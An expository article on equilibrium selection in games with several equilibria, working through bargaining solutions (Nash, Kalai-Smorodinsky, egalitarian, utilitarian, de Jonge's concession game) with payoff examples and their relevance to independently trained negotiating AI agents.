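# Bargaining over which equilibrium to play: how negotiating agents could choose a joint strategy

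## Games with several equilibria, and players who can talk first

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players will reach, or ought to reach, when a game has more than one. An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Many ordinary situations have several equilibria. For example, two firms can agree on either of two technical standards, and two drivers at a single-lane bridge can let either one cross first. If each player aims for the equilibrium they like best, they may not reach any of them, which leaves everyone worse off.

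Bargaining is one way to avoid this. Before anyone acts, the players negotiate over how they will play, much as a buyer and a seller negotiate over a price. The game they negotiate about is called the base game. The negotiation is a separate stage before it and can succeed or break down in its own ways.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a strategic game by its players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over action profiles, which specify one action for every player. The preferences are over whole profiles because each player cares about the others' actions as well as its own. A payoff function represents a player's preferences in numbers, and when outcomes depend on chance, the player prefers the lottery with the higher expected payoff. Payoffs can be used to compare a single player's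 prospects, but the definition does not make a payoff of 3 to one player worth as much as a payoff of 3 to another.

A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. When all players move once, at the same time, a pure strategy is an action, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action.

Most of the examples below come from five small games. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

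In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) traces the game to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the Rand Corporation in January 1950; Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
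|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Bach or Stravinsky (older books call it the Battle of the Sexes), two friends want to go to a concert together. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky, but both get a payoff of zero if they go to different concerts.

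| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare this game with an asymmetric version in which the row player gains a great deal from Bach and the column player loses only a little from it.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
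|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would much rather swerve than crash.

| Chicken | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

### Nash equilibrium and the cost of missing it

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Holt and Roth describe an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once.

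The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. Each of the other four games has two equilibria in pure strategies. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters both go for the stag or both go for hares. In either version of Bach or Stravinsky, the friends both go to Bach or both go to Stravinsky. In Chicken, one driver dares and the other swerves, and either can be the one who dares.

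These four games also have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and in Bach or Stravinsky it is a bad one. If the row player in the symmetric version chooses Bach with probability p, the column player expects 2p from Bach and 3(1 − p) from Stravinsky. The column player randomises only if these are equal, so p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the column player chooses Bach with probability 2/5. The friends meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, or 48% of the time in total. Each expects a payoff of (3 + 2) × 6/25 = 1.2.

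The friend who gives way in a pure equilibrium still gets 2, so each would rather give way than have both randomise. But neither can improve the outcome alone, because while one randomises with these probabilities, the other can expect at most 1.2 from either concert. They do even worse if each goes to the concert he or she prefers, or if each goes to the one the other prefers, since both then get 0.

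The mixed equilibrium does less harm in Chicken. Each driver dares with probability 1/6, so they crash in one of every 36 encounters on average. Each driver's expected payoff is about 2.67, well above the 1 that a driver gets by always giving way to an opponent who dares.

### What a shared signal adds

Mixed strategies fail in Bach or Stravinsky because the players randomise separately. If both can see the same coin, and both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails, they always meet, and each expects 2.5 before the toss. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by ignoring it, since that would mean an evening alone.

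This is a correlated equilibrium. A shared device draws a joint action by lottery and gives each player its own part as a recommendation; the lottery is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow its recommendation when the others follow theirs. The players need not all learn the same thing from the device, and keeping part of the draw private can help them. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example with a version of Chicken in which two swerving drivers get 6 each, a lone darer gets 7 while the other driver gets 2, and a crash gives 0 to both. The device picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3 and gives each driver only his own instruction. A driver with the instruction to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to have either instruction, so swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and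 daring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. He swerves. Each driver expects 5, more than the 4.5 that a public coin toss between the two pure equilibria would give. (With the payoffs in the Chicken table above this trick gains nothing, because every outcome short of a crash has the same total.)

A correlation device cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate still does better by defecting. The game's original equilibria also remain when a device is added. If one friend expects the other to ignore the coin, that friend gains nothing by following it.

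### Efficiency, guarantees and fallbacks

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available outcome is better for one player and worse for none. Efficiency therefore depends on which players and which outcomes are counted. For the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the four in the table. If the players are two sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, their customers would prefer mutual defection. In Chicken, all three outcomes without a crash are efficient for the two drivers, including the one where both swerve, which is not an equilibrium.

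A player's security level is the highest expected payoff that it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In Chicken it is 1, which a driver secures by swerving. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky it is 1.2, which the row player secures by choosing Bach with probability 2/5. The mixed equilibrium uses different probabilities but also gives each player an expected payoff of 1.2. Players who reach it by anticipating each other therefore expect no more than each could have guaranteed itself by planning for the worst.

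| Game | Pure equilibria (payoffs) | Mixed equilibrium (expected payoffs) | Security levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (1, 1) | none | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | (5, 5) and (2, 2) | (3.33, 3.33) | 2, 2 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | (1.33, 0.67) | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Chicken | (5, 1) and (1, 5) | (2.67, 2.67) | 1, 1 |

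The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players get if they negotiate without reaching agreement. The payoff table alone does not determine it. If the friends cannot agree on a concert and fall back on the mixed equilibrium, the disagreement point is (1.2, 1.2); if each goes to the concert he or she prefers, it is (0, 0). In Chicken, it could be as bad as (−9, −9).

### Why equilibrium alone does not settle play

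Nash's paper ends by remarking that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, give the players the same expected payoffs, but that "this need not occur in general". The selection problem starts from this remark. Zero-sum equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that if the players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. The players therefore don't need to agree on which one to play. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, if one player follows the equilibrium where both go to Bach and the other follows the one where both go to Stravinsky, they end up at different concerts, which is not an equilibrium.

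Aumann argues that player 1 should play its part of an equilibrium only if it believes that player 2 will do the same, which makes sense for player 2 only if it believes that player 1 will, and so on. He concedes that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument", and it is most troubling when there are several equilibria. In response, he proves that if the players start from the same prior probabilities, and each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This explains why play might have the form of an equilibrium, but not which equilibrium the players will choose, since both pure equilibria of Bach or Stravinsky, and every lottery over them, satisfy the conclusion. The theorem also assumes a common prior, which strangers may not have.

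Experiments give some support to this doubt. Holt and Roth note that people often depart from equilibrium when they first play a game, even one where they soon learn to play the equilibrium. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 unfamiliar games. They compared several forecasts of these people's choices, including one from language-model agents instructed to reason to varying depths about the other player. On average, the agents assigned 1.38 times as much probability to the choices people made as a symmetric Nash equilibrium did.

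Selecting an equilibrium is harder when the players rank the equilibria differently. Stastny and colleagues call a game a pure coordination problem when it has several efficient equilibria and the players have identical interests over them. In their example, both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. Strangers can still fail to match, but any message that gets through solves the problem, because neither player cares which equilibrium they choose. In a mixed-motive coordination game, such as Chicken or either version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players rank the efficient equilibria differently. A message such as "Let us go to Bach" then proposes both a way to meet and a way to share the benefit of meeting. Stastny and colleagues call such a game a "bargaining problem". In Nash's older sense, the term means a set of attainable payoff pairs together with a disagreement point.

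The Stag Hunt fits neither description. It has one efficient equilibrium, which both hunters prefer, but trying for it is risky because a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing.

### Selection without bargaining

Game theorists have proposed several ways to pick an equilibrium without negotiation. The least formal is Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that stands out to all the players, perhaps because of precedent, a label or symmetry. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the café where they always meet. Focal points work among people with a shared past, but they are harder to turn into a theory because what stands out depends on the players.

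Symmetry can make an equilibrium salient in the widest range of games, since every finite symmetric game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, as Stastny and colleagues note. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, however, this is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of only 1.2. Players who use symmetry to choose an equilibrium get a good outcome only when they also have a fair coin that both can see. Asymmetric games may have no comparable focal point.

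Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for every player than any other. In the Stag Hunt, this is the equilibrium where everyone hunts the stag. Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium in a mixed-motive coordination game, because no equilibrium is best for everybody.

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed, instead selects the equilibrium that is safer when the players are unsure of each other. In a game with two players and two actions, one computes what each player would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium, and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. In the Stag Hunt, when both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares loses 5 − 4 = 1, so the product is 1. When both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag loses 2, so the product is 4. Risk dominance therefore selects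 hares. Hares are also the better choice if the partner is equally likely to hunt either, since they are then worth 3 on average and the stag 2.5. Hunting the stag is better only for a hunter who is more than two-thirds sure that the partner will hunt it too.

So the two criteria disagree about the simplest game where both apply. Harsanyi and Selten, who invented them, put payoff dominance first in their 1988 book, but in 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and favoured risk dominance.

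Risk dominance does not select an equilibrium in the mixed-motive games set out above, because the products tie in each one. They are 3 × 2 and 2 × 3 in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 in the asymmetric version, and 2 × 10 for either equilibrium of Chicken. The ties are partly an accident of the numbers. With 5 in place of 4 in the asymmetric game, risk dominance would select Bach, but the column player could then fairly ask why a measure of riskiness should decide which player gets their preferred equilibrium.

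Players can also reach an equilibrium by learning. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that learning systems often have many equilibria of widely varying quality, and that most research in the area aims only to reach one of them. Which one they reach depends on the learning rule. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action, usually picking a better-paying one but sometimes making a mistake. In the Stag Hunt above, this rule leads the players to hunt hare as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a rule that, under certain conditions, favours the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which in the Stag Hunt is hunting stag. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, that second rule would settle on Bach, since 4 + 1 exceeds 2 + 2. Whoever chose the rule would then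 have decided which player does better, by adding up payoffs that may not be comparable.

### Agents that meet as strangers

All these substitutes for bargaining depend on something the players share, whether a history, a sense of what is salient or a common way of learning. AI agents from different developers may share very little of this. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that each train a system to negotiate on their behalf, separately and in advance, and deploy it without coordinating with each other. Each company is a principal, the party for whom an agent acts. An agent that has trained only with copies of itself can learn a convention for asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky that works well among those copies, such as always playing Bach, and then meet an agent that has learned to always play Stravinsky. Both then get 0. If they meet only once, in a high-stakes negotiation, they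 have no later rounds in which to adjust. However, such agents may be able to exchange messages before they act, and their developers can decide in advance how the agents should use them.

### Three ways to negotiate over play

What players can achieve by negotiating depends above all on what makes them keep their agreement. If the agreement is binding, either because they cannot break it or because an outside power such as a court enforces it, they can choose a joint strategy that is not an equilibrium. The prisoners can agree to cooperate, and the drivers can agree that both will swerve. Holt and Roth note that theorists long kept a separate branch, cooperative game theory, for games with enforceable agreements. A later trend, the "Nash program", models enforcement as part of the game, so that signing a contract is one of the moves.

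If nothing enforces an agreement, the players have only cheap talk, meaning messages that neither bind anyone nor change the payoffs. The agreement then has to be self-enforcing, so that each party wants to keep it if it expects the others to keep it. Holt and Roth offer self-enforcing agreement as one interpretation of Nash equilibrium. An agreement to go to Bach is self-enforcing, but an agreement to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not. Even when self-enforcing agreements exist, talk may not bring the players to one, since each may hold out for the one it prefers.

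Players who cannot talk at all can still bargain in imagination, with each working out what the two would have agreed on and playing its part of that agreement. This method needs the least equipment but the most similar reasoning, because two players who imagine different negotiations will fail to coordinate. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both might well conclude that they would have tossed a coin, but they still need a coin that both can see and the same understanding of what heads means. The asymmetric game is harder because two players who each imagine a fair and sensible negotiation could arrive at any of three outcomes. Stastny and colleagues point out that Bach gives the highest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and a fair coin toss between the two gives the highest product of expected payoffs.

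## Bargaining solutions as rules for choosing an equilibrium

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash took up an older question from economics about what two parties will agree on when both gain from a deal but each prefers a different one. He reduced the question to the set S of payoff pairs that the parties can attain by agreeing and the disagreement point d. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from S for every such problem. *Information Bargaining* (2025), a paper on negotiation between a sender and a receiver of information, points out that this definition leaves out who makes the first offer and how long the talks last.

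To choose an equilibrium with such a rule, players list the payoff pairs that an agreement could give them, work out what happens without one, apply the rule, and play the joint strategy that yields the chosen pair. Most of the examples below assume that players who fail to agree also fail to coordinate and get (0, 0). The next section takes up the harder question of where the disagreement point comes from.

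### Which payoffs are attainable

Before the players can apply any rule, they have to know which set of payoffs they are choosing from. The narrowest set contains only the payoffs of Nash equilibria. A wider set contains the payoffs of correlated equilibria, for which the players need a shared device that both trust. The widest set contains the payoffs of all joint strategies and all lotteries over them, and it is the right set only if something enforces the players' agreement.

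In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no correlation device can produce cooperation, so both of the narrower sets contain only (1, 1). This pair is efficient among equilibria only because it is the only equilibrium pair, and it is inefficient among all joint strategies because both players prefer (3, 3). If an agent tells its principal that it has negotiated an efficient equilibrium, the principal still needs to know which alternatives the agent compared it with.

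All three sets differ in Aumann's version of Chicken, where the drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash, and if only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 4.67. Both can do better with a device that gives each driver private instructions. In the best such lottery, both swerve half the time and each dares alone a quarter of the time, so each expects 5.25. If the instructions had both swerve any more often, a driver told to swerve would gain by daring. With a binding agreement, both drivers can always swerve and get 6 each.

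| Attainable payoffs | Prisoner's Dilemma | Aumann's Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria only | (1, 1) | (4.67, 4.67) |
| Correlated equilibria | (1, 1) | (5.25, 5.25) |
| All joint strategies | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |

If failed talks lead to mutual defection in the first game and a crash in the second, all four bargaining solutions defined below pick these pairs. The rows therefore differ only because of the attainable set.

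An equilibrium can also stop being efficient when the set grows. In the Chicken game of the previous section, the mixed equilibrium gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.67. It is efficient among Nash equilibria because each pure equilibrium, with payoffs (5, 1) or (1, 5), is worse for one of the drivers. But if the drivers can toss a public coin to choose between the pure equilibria, each driver's expected payoff is 3, so the mixed equilibrium is no longer efficient.

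*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies a setting closer to a real planning problem. Two travellers cross a network towards different destinations, and at some points, such as a gate that takes time to open, they get through faster together. Each chooses a whole route in advance. In one example, the quickest shared route passes a point where the first traveller would rather leave for its own destination, so staying on that route together is not an equilibrium. The travellers can still cooperate in equilibrium by taking a detour around that point, but both then arrive later than if they could rely on each other to stay on the quickest route. A bargaining rule that chooses only among equilibria cannot recover this lost time. Where several equilibria are undominated, switching between them can make one traveller faster only by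 making the other slower, and the paper uses bargaining solutions to choose among them.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the efficient outcomes are the same whether the players choose among correlated equilibria or all joint strategies. Neither player benefits from going to different concerts, so the efficient payoffs lie on the line between (4, 1) and (2, 2) in both cases. This makes the game convenient for comparing the bargaining solutions themselves.

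### Four solutions and one worked example

The standard theory assumes that the players can use lotteries, so S contains every mixture of its members and is therefore convex. The theory also assumes that S is closed and bounded and that at least one pair in it gives each player more than d does. Here x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs, and a₁ and a₂ are the most that each could get in S without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff.

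| Solution | Which pair it picks from S |
|---|---|
| Nash | The pair, no worse than d for either player, with the largest product of gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The best pair at which (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian | The best pair at which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ |
| Utilitarian | The pair with the largest sum, x₁ + x₂ |

The Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions each rank outcomes with a welfare function, a formula that combines the players' payoffs. The Nash solution uses the product of the payoffs, the egalitarian solution uses the minimum, and the utilitarian solution uses the sum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives both players the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

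Suppose the two friends in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky agree on a lottery that sends both to Bach with probability p and to Stravinsky otherwise. The row player's expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and the column player's is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Raising p by 0.1 raises the row player's expected payoff by 0.2 and lowers the column player's by 0.1. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the four solutions are as follows.

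The Nash solution maximises (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². The slope of this expression is 2 − 4p, which is zero at p = 1/2, so the friends toss a fair coin and have expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

Here, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their highest possible payoffs, which are 4 for the row player and 2 for the column player. This requires (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2, which again gives p = 1/2. Each friend gets three quarters of his or her highest possible payoff.

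The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the payoffs, (2 + 2p) + (2 − p) = 4 + p. This sum grows with p, so the friends always go to Bach and get payoffs of (4, 1).

The egalitarian solution requires 2 + 2p = 2 − p, so p = 0. They always go to Stravinsky, for (2, 2).

All of these pairs are efficient, and the friends can reach each one in a correlated equilibrium, so neither efficiency nor stability is a reason to choose one pair over another. The solutions differ in their axioms, the general properties that each rule satisfies across all bargaining problems.

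### What Nash's axioms commit the players to

Nash's solution is the only rule on convex problems that satisfies four axioms. Pareto efficiency requires the chosen pair to be efficient within S. Symmetry requires the players to get equal payoffs if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. Scale invariance requires that the choice not change when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose the same pair again if the set shrinks but still contains that pair.

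The proof shows what each axiom does. Scale invariance lets us rescale the payoffs so that d is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). Every pair in S then lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, because S contains all mixtures of its pairs, and mixing a little of any pair above the line into (1, 1) would give a larger product. We can therefore enclose S in a symmetric triangle whose upper edge lies on that line. In the triangle, symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (1, 1). Cutting the triangle back to S removes only pairs that the rule did not choose, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the choice is still (1, 1).

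Efficiency is hard to object to as long as the set S is the right one and the agreement harms nobody outside it. Symmetry is the fairness claim that nothing outside the payoffs, such as wealth, seniority or skill at haggling, entitles a player to more. This may be unrealistic as a prediction of how real bargainers behave. A weighted version of the Nash solution relaxes symmetry by raising the two gains to different powers before multiplying them, but it requires some way to choose those weights. Most of the dispute is about the other two axioms.

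### Options that nobody chose

Independence of irrelevant alternatives seems to require only consistency. If two friends agree that a fair coin toss is their best option, they have no obvious reason to abandon it when someone removes an option they rejected.

But removing an option can change how much each friend appears to be giving up. Suppose the friends can no longer choose Bach with a probability above 1/2. The fair coin is still available, so the Nash solution still picks (3, 1.5). This is now the row player's best possible outcome and the column player's worst among the efficient ones, so the column player can complain that the row player has conceded nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution addresses this complaint by giving each player the same fraction of their highest possible payoff. The row player's highest possible payoff has fallen from 4 to 3, so equal fractions require (2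 + 2p)/3 = (2 − p)/2, which gives p = 2/7 and payoffs of about (2.57, 1.71).

A second example makes the set larger instead. Suppose two players can attain anything on or below a frontier that runs straight from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and then straight to (100, 0). The Nash solution is (75, 75). Now suppose the frontier rises, so that it runs straight from (0, 100) to (100, 70) before dropping to (100, 0). Whatever player 1 gets, player 2 can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the improvement leaves player 2 with 5 less.

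Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also gives a unique solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that a player not lose when the set of feasible payoffs expands in that player's favour and the other player's highest possible payoff stays the same. In the example, their solution moves from (75, 75) to about (76.9, 76.9), so both players gain.

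Under this axiom, outcomes nobody would seriously accept can influence the result. In the ticket example, read in reverse, the row player gains 0.43 because more extreme lotteries become available, even though the friends use none of them. An agent negotiating under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore has a reason to search for outcomes that are very good for its own side, even if the other side is unlikely to agree to them. Whether this is an abuse depends on whether the best outcome a player could hope for is a fair measure of what it gives up by compromising. The Nash solution is harder to manipulate in this way when each side drafts part of the list of options.

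The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also be inefficient with more than two players. Suppose three players can attain (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), any mixture of the two, and anything less. Each player can get at most 1, and the largest fraction of that maximum they can all get is 1/2. But the third player could get 1 without reducing the others' payoffs, so (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is inefficient. Alvin Roth published an impossibility result for bargaining among larger groups in 1979, which appears in the collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*.

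### Whose units?

Rescaling a player's payoffs does not change the preferences they represent, so a scale-invariant bargaining rule uses only the information about preferences that the payoffs contain. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, but the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are not.

Multiplying all the column player's payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky by three shows the difference. The friends' preferences stay the same, but the lottery's expected payoffs become (2 + 2p, 6 − 3p).

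| Solution | Probability of Bach, original units | Probability of Bach, column player's units tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 4/5 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian solution switches from always Bach to always Stravinsky. The egalitarian solution moves the other way, from never Bach to Bach four times in five, because the column player now appears to be doing very well and so can give way. Agents who report their own payoffs gain by exaggerating them under the utilitarian rule and by understating them under the egalitarian rule. Players can use either rule only if they agree on how to compare a unit of one player's payoff with a unit of the other's.

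One objection to scale invariance is that fairness sometimes depends on comparing how much each player has at stake. Suppose the row player will lose a job by missing the Bach concert, while the column player finds Bach a little dull. Most people would say that this difference matters. The Nash solution cannot take it into account, because making the row player's stake a thousand times larger multiplies every product by a thousand and leaves p at 1/2, the same coin toss as before.

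The egalitarian solution takes the comparison between the players' utilities as given. If the attainable set grows in any way while the disagreement point stays fixed, neither player loses. This is a stronger guarantee than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution offers. In a 1977 paper subtitled "Interpersonal Utility Comparisons", Kalai studied the broader family of proportional solutions, in which the players' gains stand in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the member with a ratio of one to one. An obvious objection is that equality can require one player to give up more than the other gains. In the original units, the egalitarian friends give up 2 for the row player to save 1 for the column player, and they would do the same if Bach were worth 400 to the row player.

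The utilitarian solution has the opposite fault. It counts that 400 in full but ignores both who gets it and the disagreement point. If the column player had an outside option worth 1.2, the plain utilitarian rule would still send both friends to Bach, and the column player would do better to walk out. To be useful in a negotiation, the rule has to choose only among pairs that both players prefer to disagreement. It may also fail to select a single outcome. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, every lottery between the two concerts has a total of 5, so the rule permits all of them.

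Sometimes the outcomes have a natural unit. Shedlezki and Agmon measure each route by its travel time, and their travellers could agree to count everyone's minutes equally. This would give them a common scale, though a minute may still matter more to a traveller who is about to miss a train.

### When the players cannot use lotteries

Nash's proof depends on mixtures. Without them, the friends have only two efficient equilibria to choose from, Bach at (4, 1) and Stravinsky at (2, 2), and the two compromise solutions no longer select one. The Nash solution ties because the product of gains is 4 for both equilibria (4 × 1 and 2 × 2). Risk dominance fails in this game because of the same tie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no pair with equal fractions to pick. Picking the pair with the largest minimum fraction instead also produces a tie, because Bach gives the friends 100% and 50% of their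 best hopes and Stravinsky gives them 50% and 100%. The utilitarian rule still picks Bach, and the egalitarian rule, in its version that maximises the smaller gain, still picks Stravinsky.

When a rule produces a tie, agents that apply it separately may break the tie differently. One might choose Bach and the other Stravinsky, and both would get 0. This problem arises even when the agents have identical interests. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that treating a game with a common payoff as a single planner's problem preserves the best attainable value but loses the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will select. Similarly, a bargaining solution picks a payoff pair, but the agents need a further convention if several joint strategies yield that pair or several pairs tie.

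If the friends expect to go to many concerts, they can alternate, which gives the same average payoffs as the coin. If they will go only once, they could use a rule based only on their rankings of the options. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, showed that only two such rules, which they call Unanimity Compromise and Rational Compromise, satisfy a basic set of properties. Under Unanimity Compromise, each party works down its own ranking at the same pace until they reach an option that both have accepted. Because these rules don't use payoff numbers, they avoid the problem of comparing units.

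If there are only two options and the friends rank them in opposite orders, however, both friends reach both options at the second step, and the rule ties again. If the list also includes a fair coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky, the coin toss is both friends' second choice and the rule selects it. But the result then depends on which options are listed, because adding more options near one end moves the outcome towards that end. For example, if the list has five options, in which the probability of Bach is 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0, the friends' rankings are exact opposites and the rule picks the middle option, 0.8.

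### De Jonge's concession game

In *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023), de Jonge also starts with a finite list of possible agreements. He asks how far a negotiating agent should concede to its opponent, and points out that classical answers such as Nash's assume a continuous space of outcomes. In 2020, he and Zhang had proposed modelling the negotiation as a game, called the concession game, and taking one of its equilibria as the solution.

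Suppose there are only two possible offers. One is worth 40 to the row agent and 60 to the column agent, and the other is worth 60 to the row agent and 40 to the column agent. Each agent can hold out for the offer it prefers or be ready to concede. If both hold out, they get nothing. If both are ready to concede, assume each offer is equally likely to go through.

| Concession game | Hold out | Concede |
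|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Concede | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This game has the structure of Chicken. In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent holds out and the other concedes. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent concedes with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 48, and the talks fail one time in 25. So the bargaining problem has become a game with several equilibria, which is the problem a bargaining solution was meant to solve.

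De Jonge avoids this circularity with a general rule for choosing among the equilibria of a two-player game. He assumes that the agent will play the row and column positions equally often, or with equal probability. If an equilibrium pays u₁ to the row player and u₂ to the column player, an agent that always plays it expects ½u₁ + ½u₂. The agent therefore does best under the equilibrium with the largest u₁ + u₂.

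This argument leads to the utilitarian choice without assuming that the agent cares about anyone else. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that is equally likely to be either player expects 2.5 from always going to Bach, 2 from always going to Stravinsky, and 2.25 from a fair coin flip between them. Its opponent has the same expected payoffs, so the agents have no conflict of interest before they learn their positions. In the 1950s, John Harsanyi similarly argued in moral philosophy that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would want it to have the highest average utility.

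In the concession game above, the argument rules out the mixed equilibrium, where the agent expects only 48, but the two pure equilibria tie because each has a sum of 100 and is worth 50 to the agent. The agents still need a convention, such as having the row agent concede. Any convention that both know will do, because over many games each of them benefits from it half the time. If the first offer were worth 45 and 60, they would choose it without a convention, because its sum would be 105.

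### How much depends on equal roles

The assumption need not hold exactly. Suppose an agent is in the row position with probability q. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, it expects 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, so it prefers Bach whenever q is above 1/3. Its opponent is in the row position with probability 1 − q, so it prefers Bach whenever q is below 2/3. Between those limits, both agents prefer Bach, the equilibrium with the larger sum. Outside them, the agents prefer different equilibria. If q is 0.2, for example, the agent expects 1.6 from Bach and prefers Stravinsky, while its opponent expects 3.4 from Bach and prefers Bach.

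How much imbalance it takes to undermine the argument depends on the game. If one equilibrium gives the row player g more than the other equilibrium does, and the column player l less, an agent prefers it when q is above l/(g + l). In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, g is 2 and l is 1, so the threshold is 1/3. In the concession game with offers of 40/60 and 60/40, g and l are both 20, so the threshold is exactly 1/2 and even the slightest imbalance makes the agents prefer different equilibria. The argument is therefore strong when one side would gain much more than the other would lose, and weak when the dispute is mostly about who gets the larger share.

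Many agents will not take each role equally often. A retailer's purchasing agent is always the buyer, and a landlord's agent always represents the landlord. A sum-maximising rule that regularly favours sellers would be a poor choice for the retailer, and de Jonge's argument does not apply there because it assumes equal roles. Even an agent that is the row player in half its negotiations cannot expect its gains and losses to balance if those negotiations are all small ones.

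In the concession game, payoffs can depend on the position a player occupies, as when two traders sometimes buy and sometimes sell, but in Bach or Stravinsky they depend on each player's own tastes. The row player is the friend who prefers Bach, so an agent that always represents that friend will always be in the same position. For the equal-roles argument to apply, the agent would have to serve many principals with varied tastes, and its developer would have to judge it by its average result. The developer might be content with that average, but it doesn't help the principal who gets 1 instead of 2.

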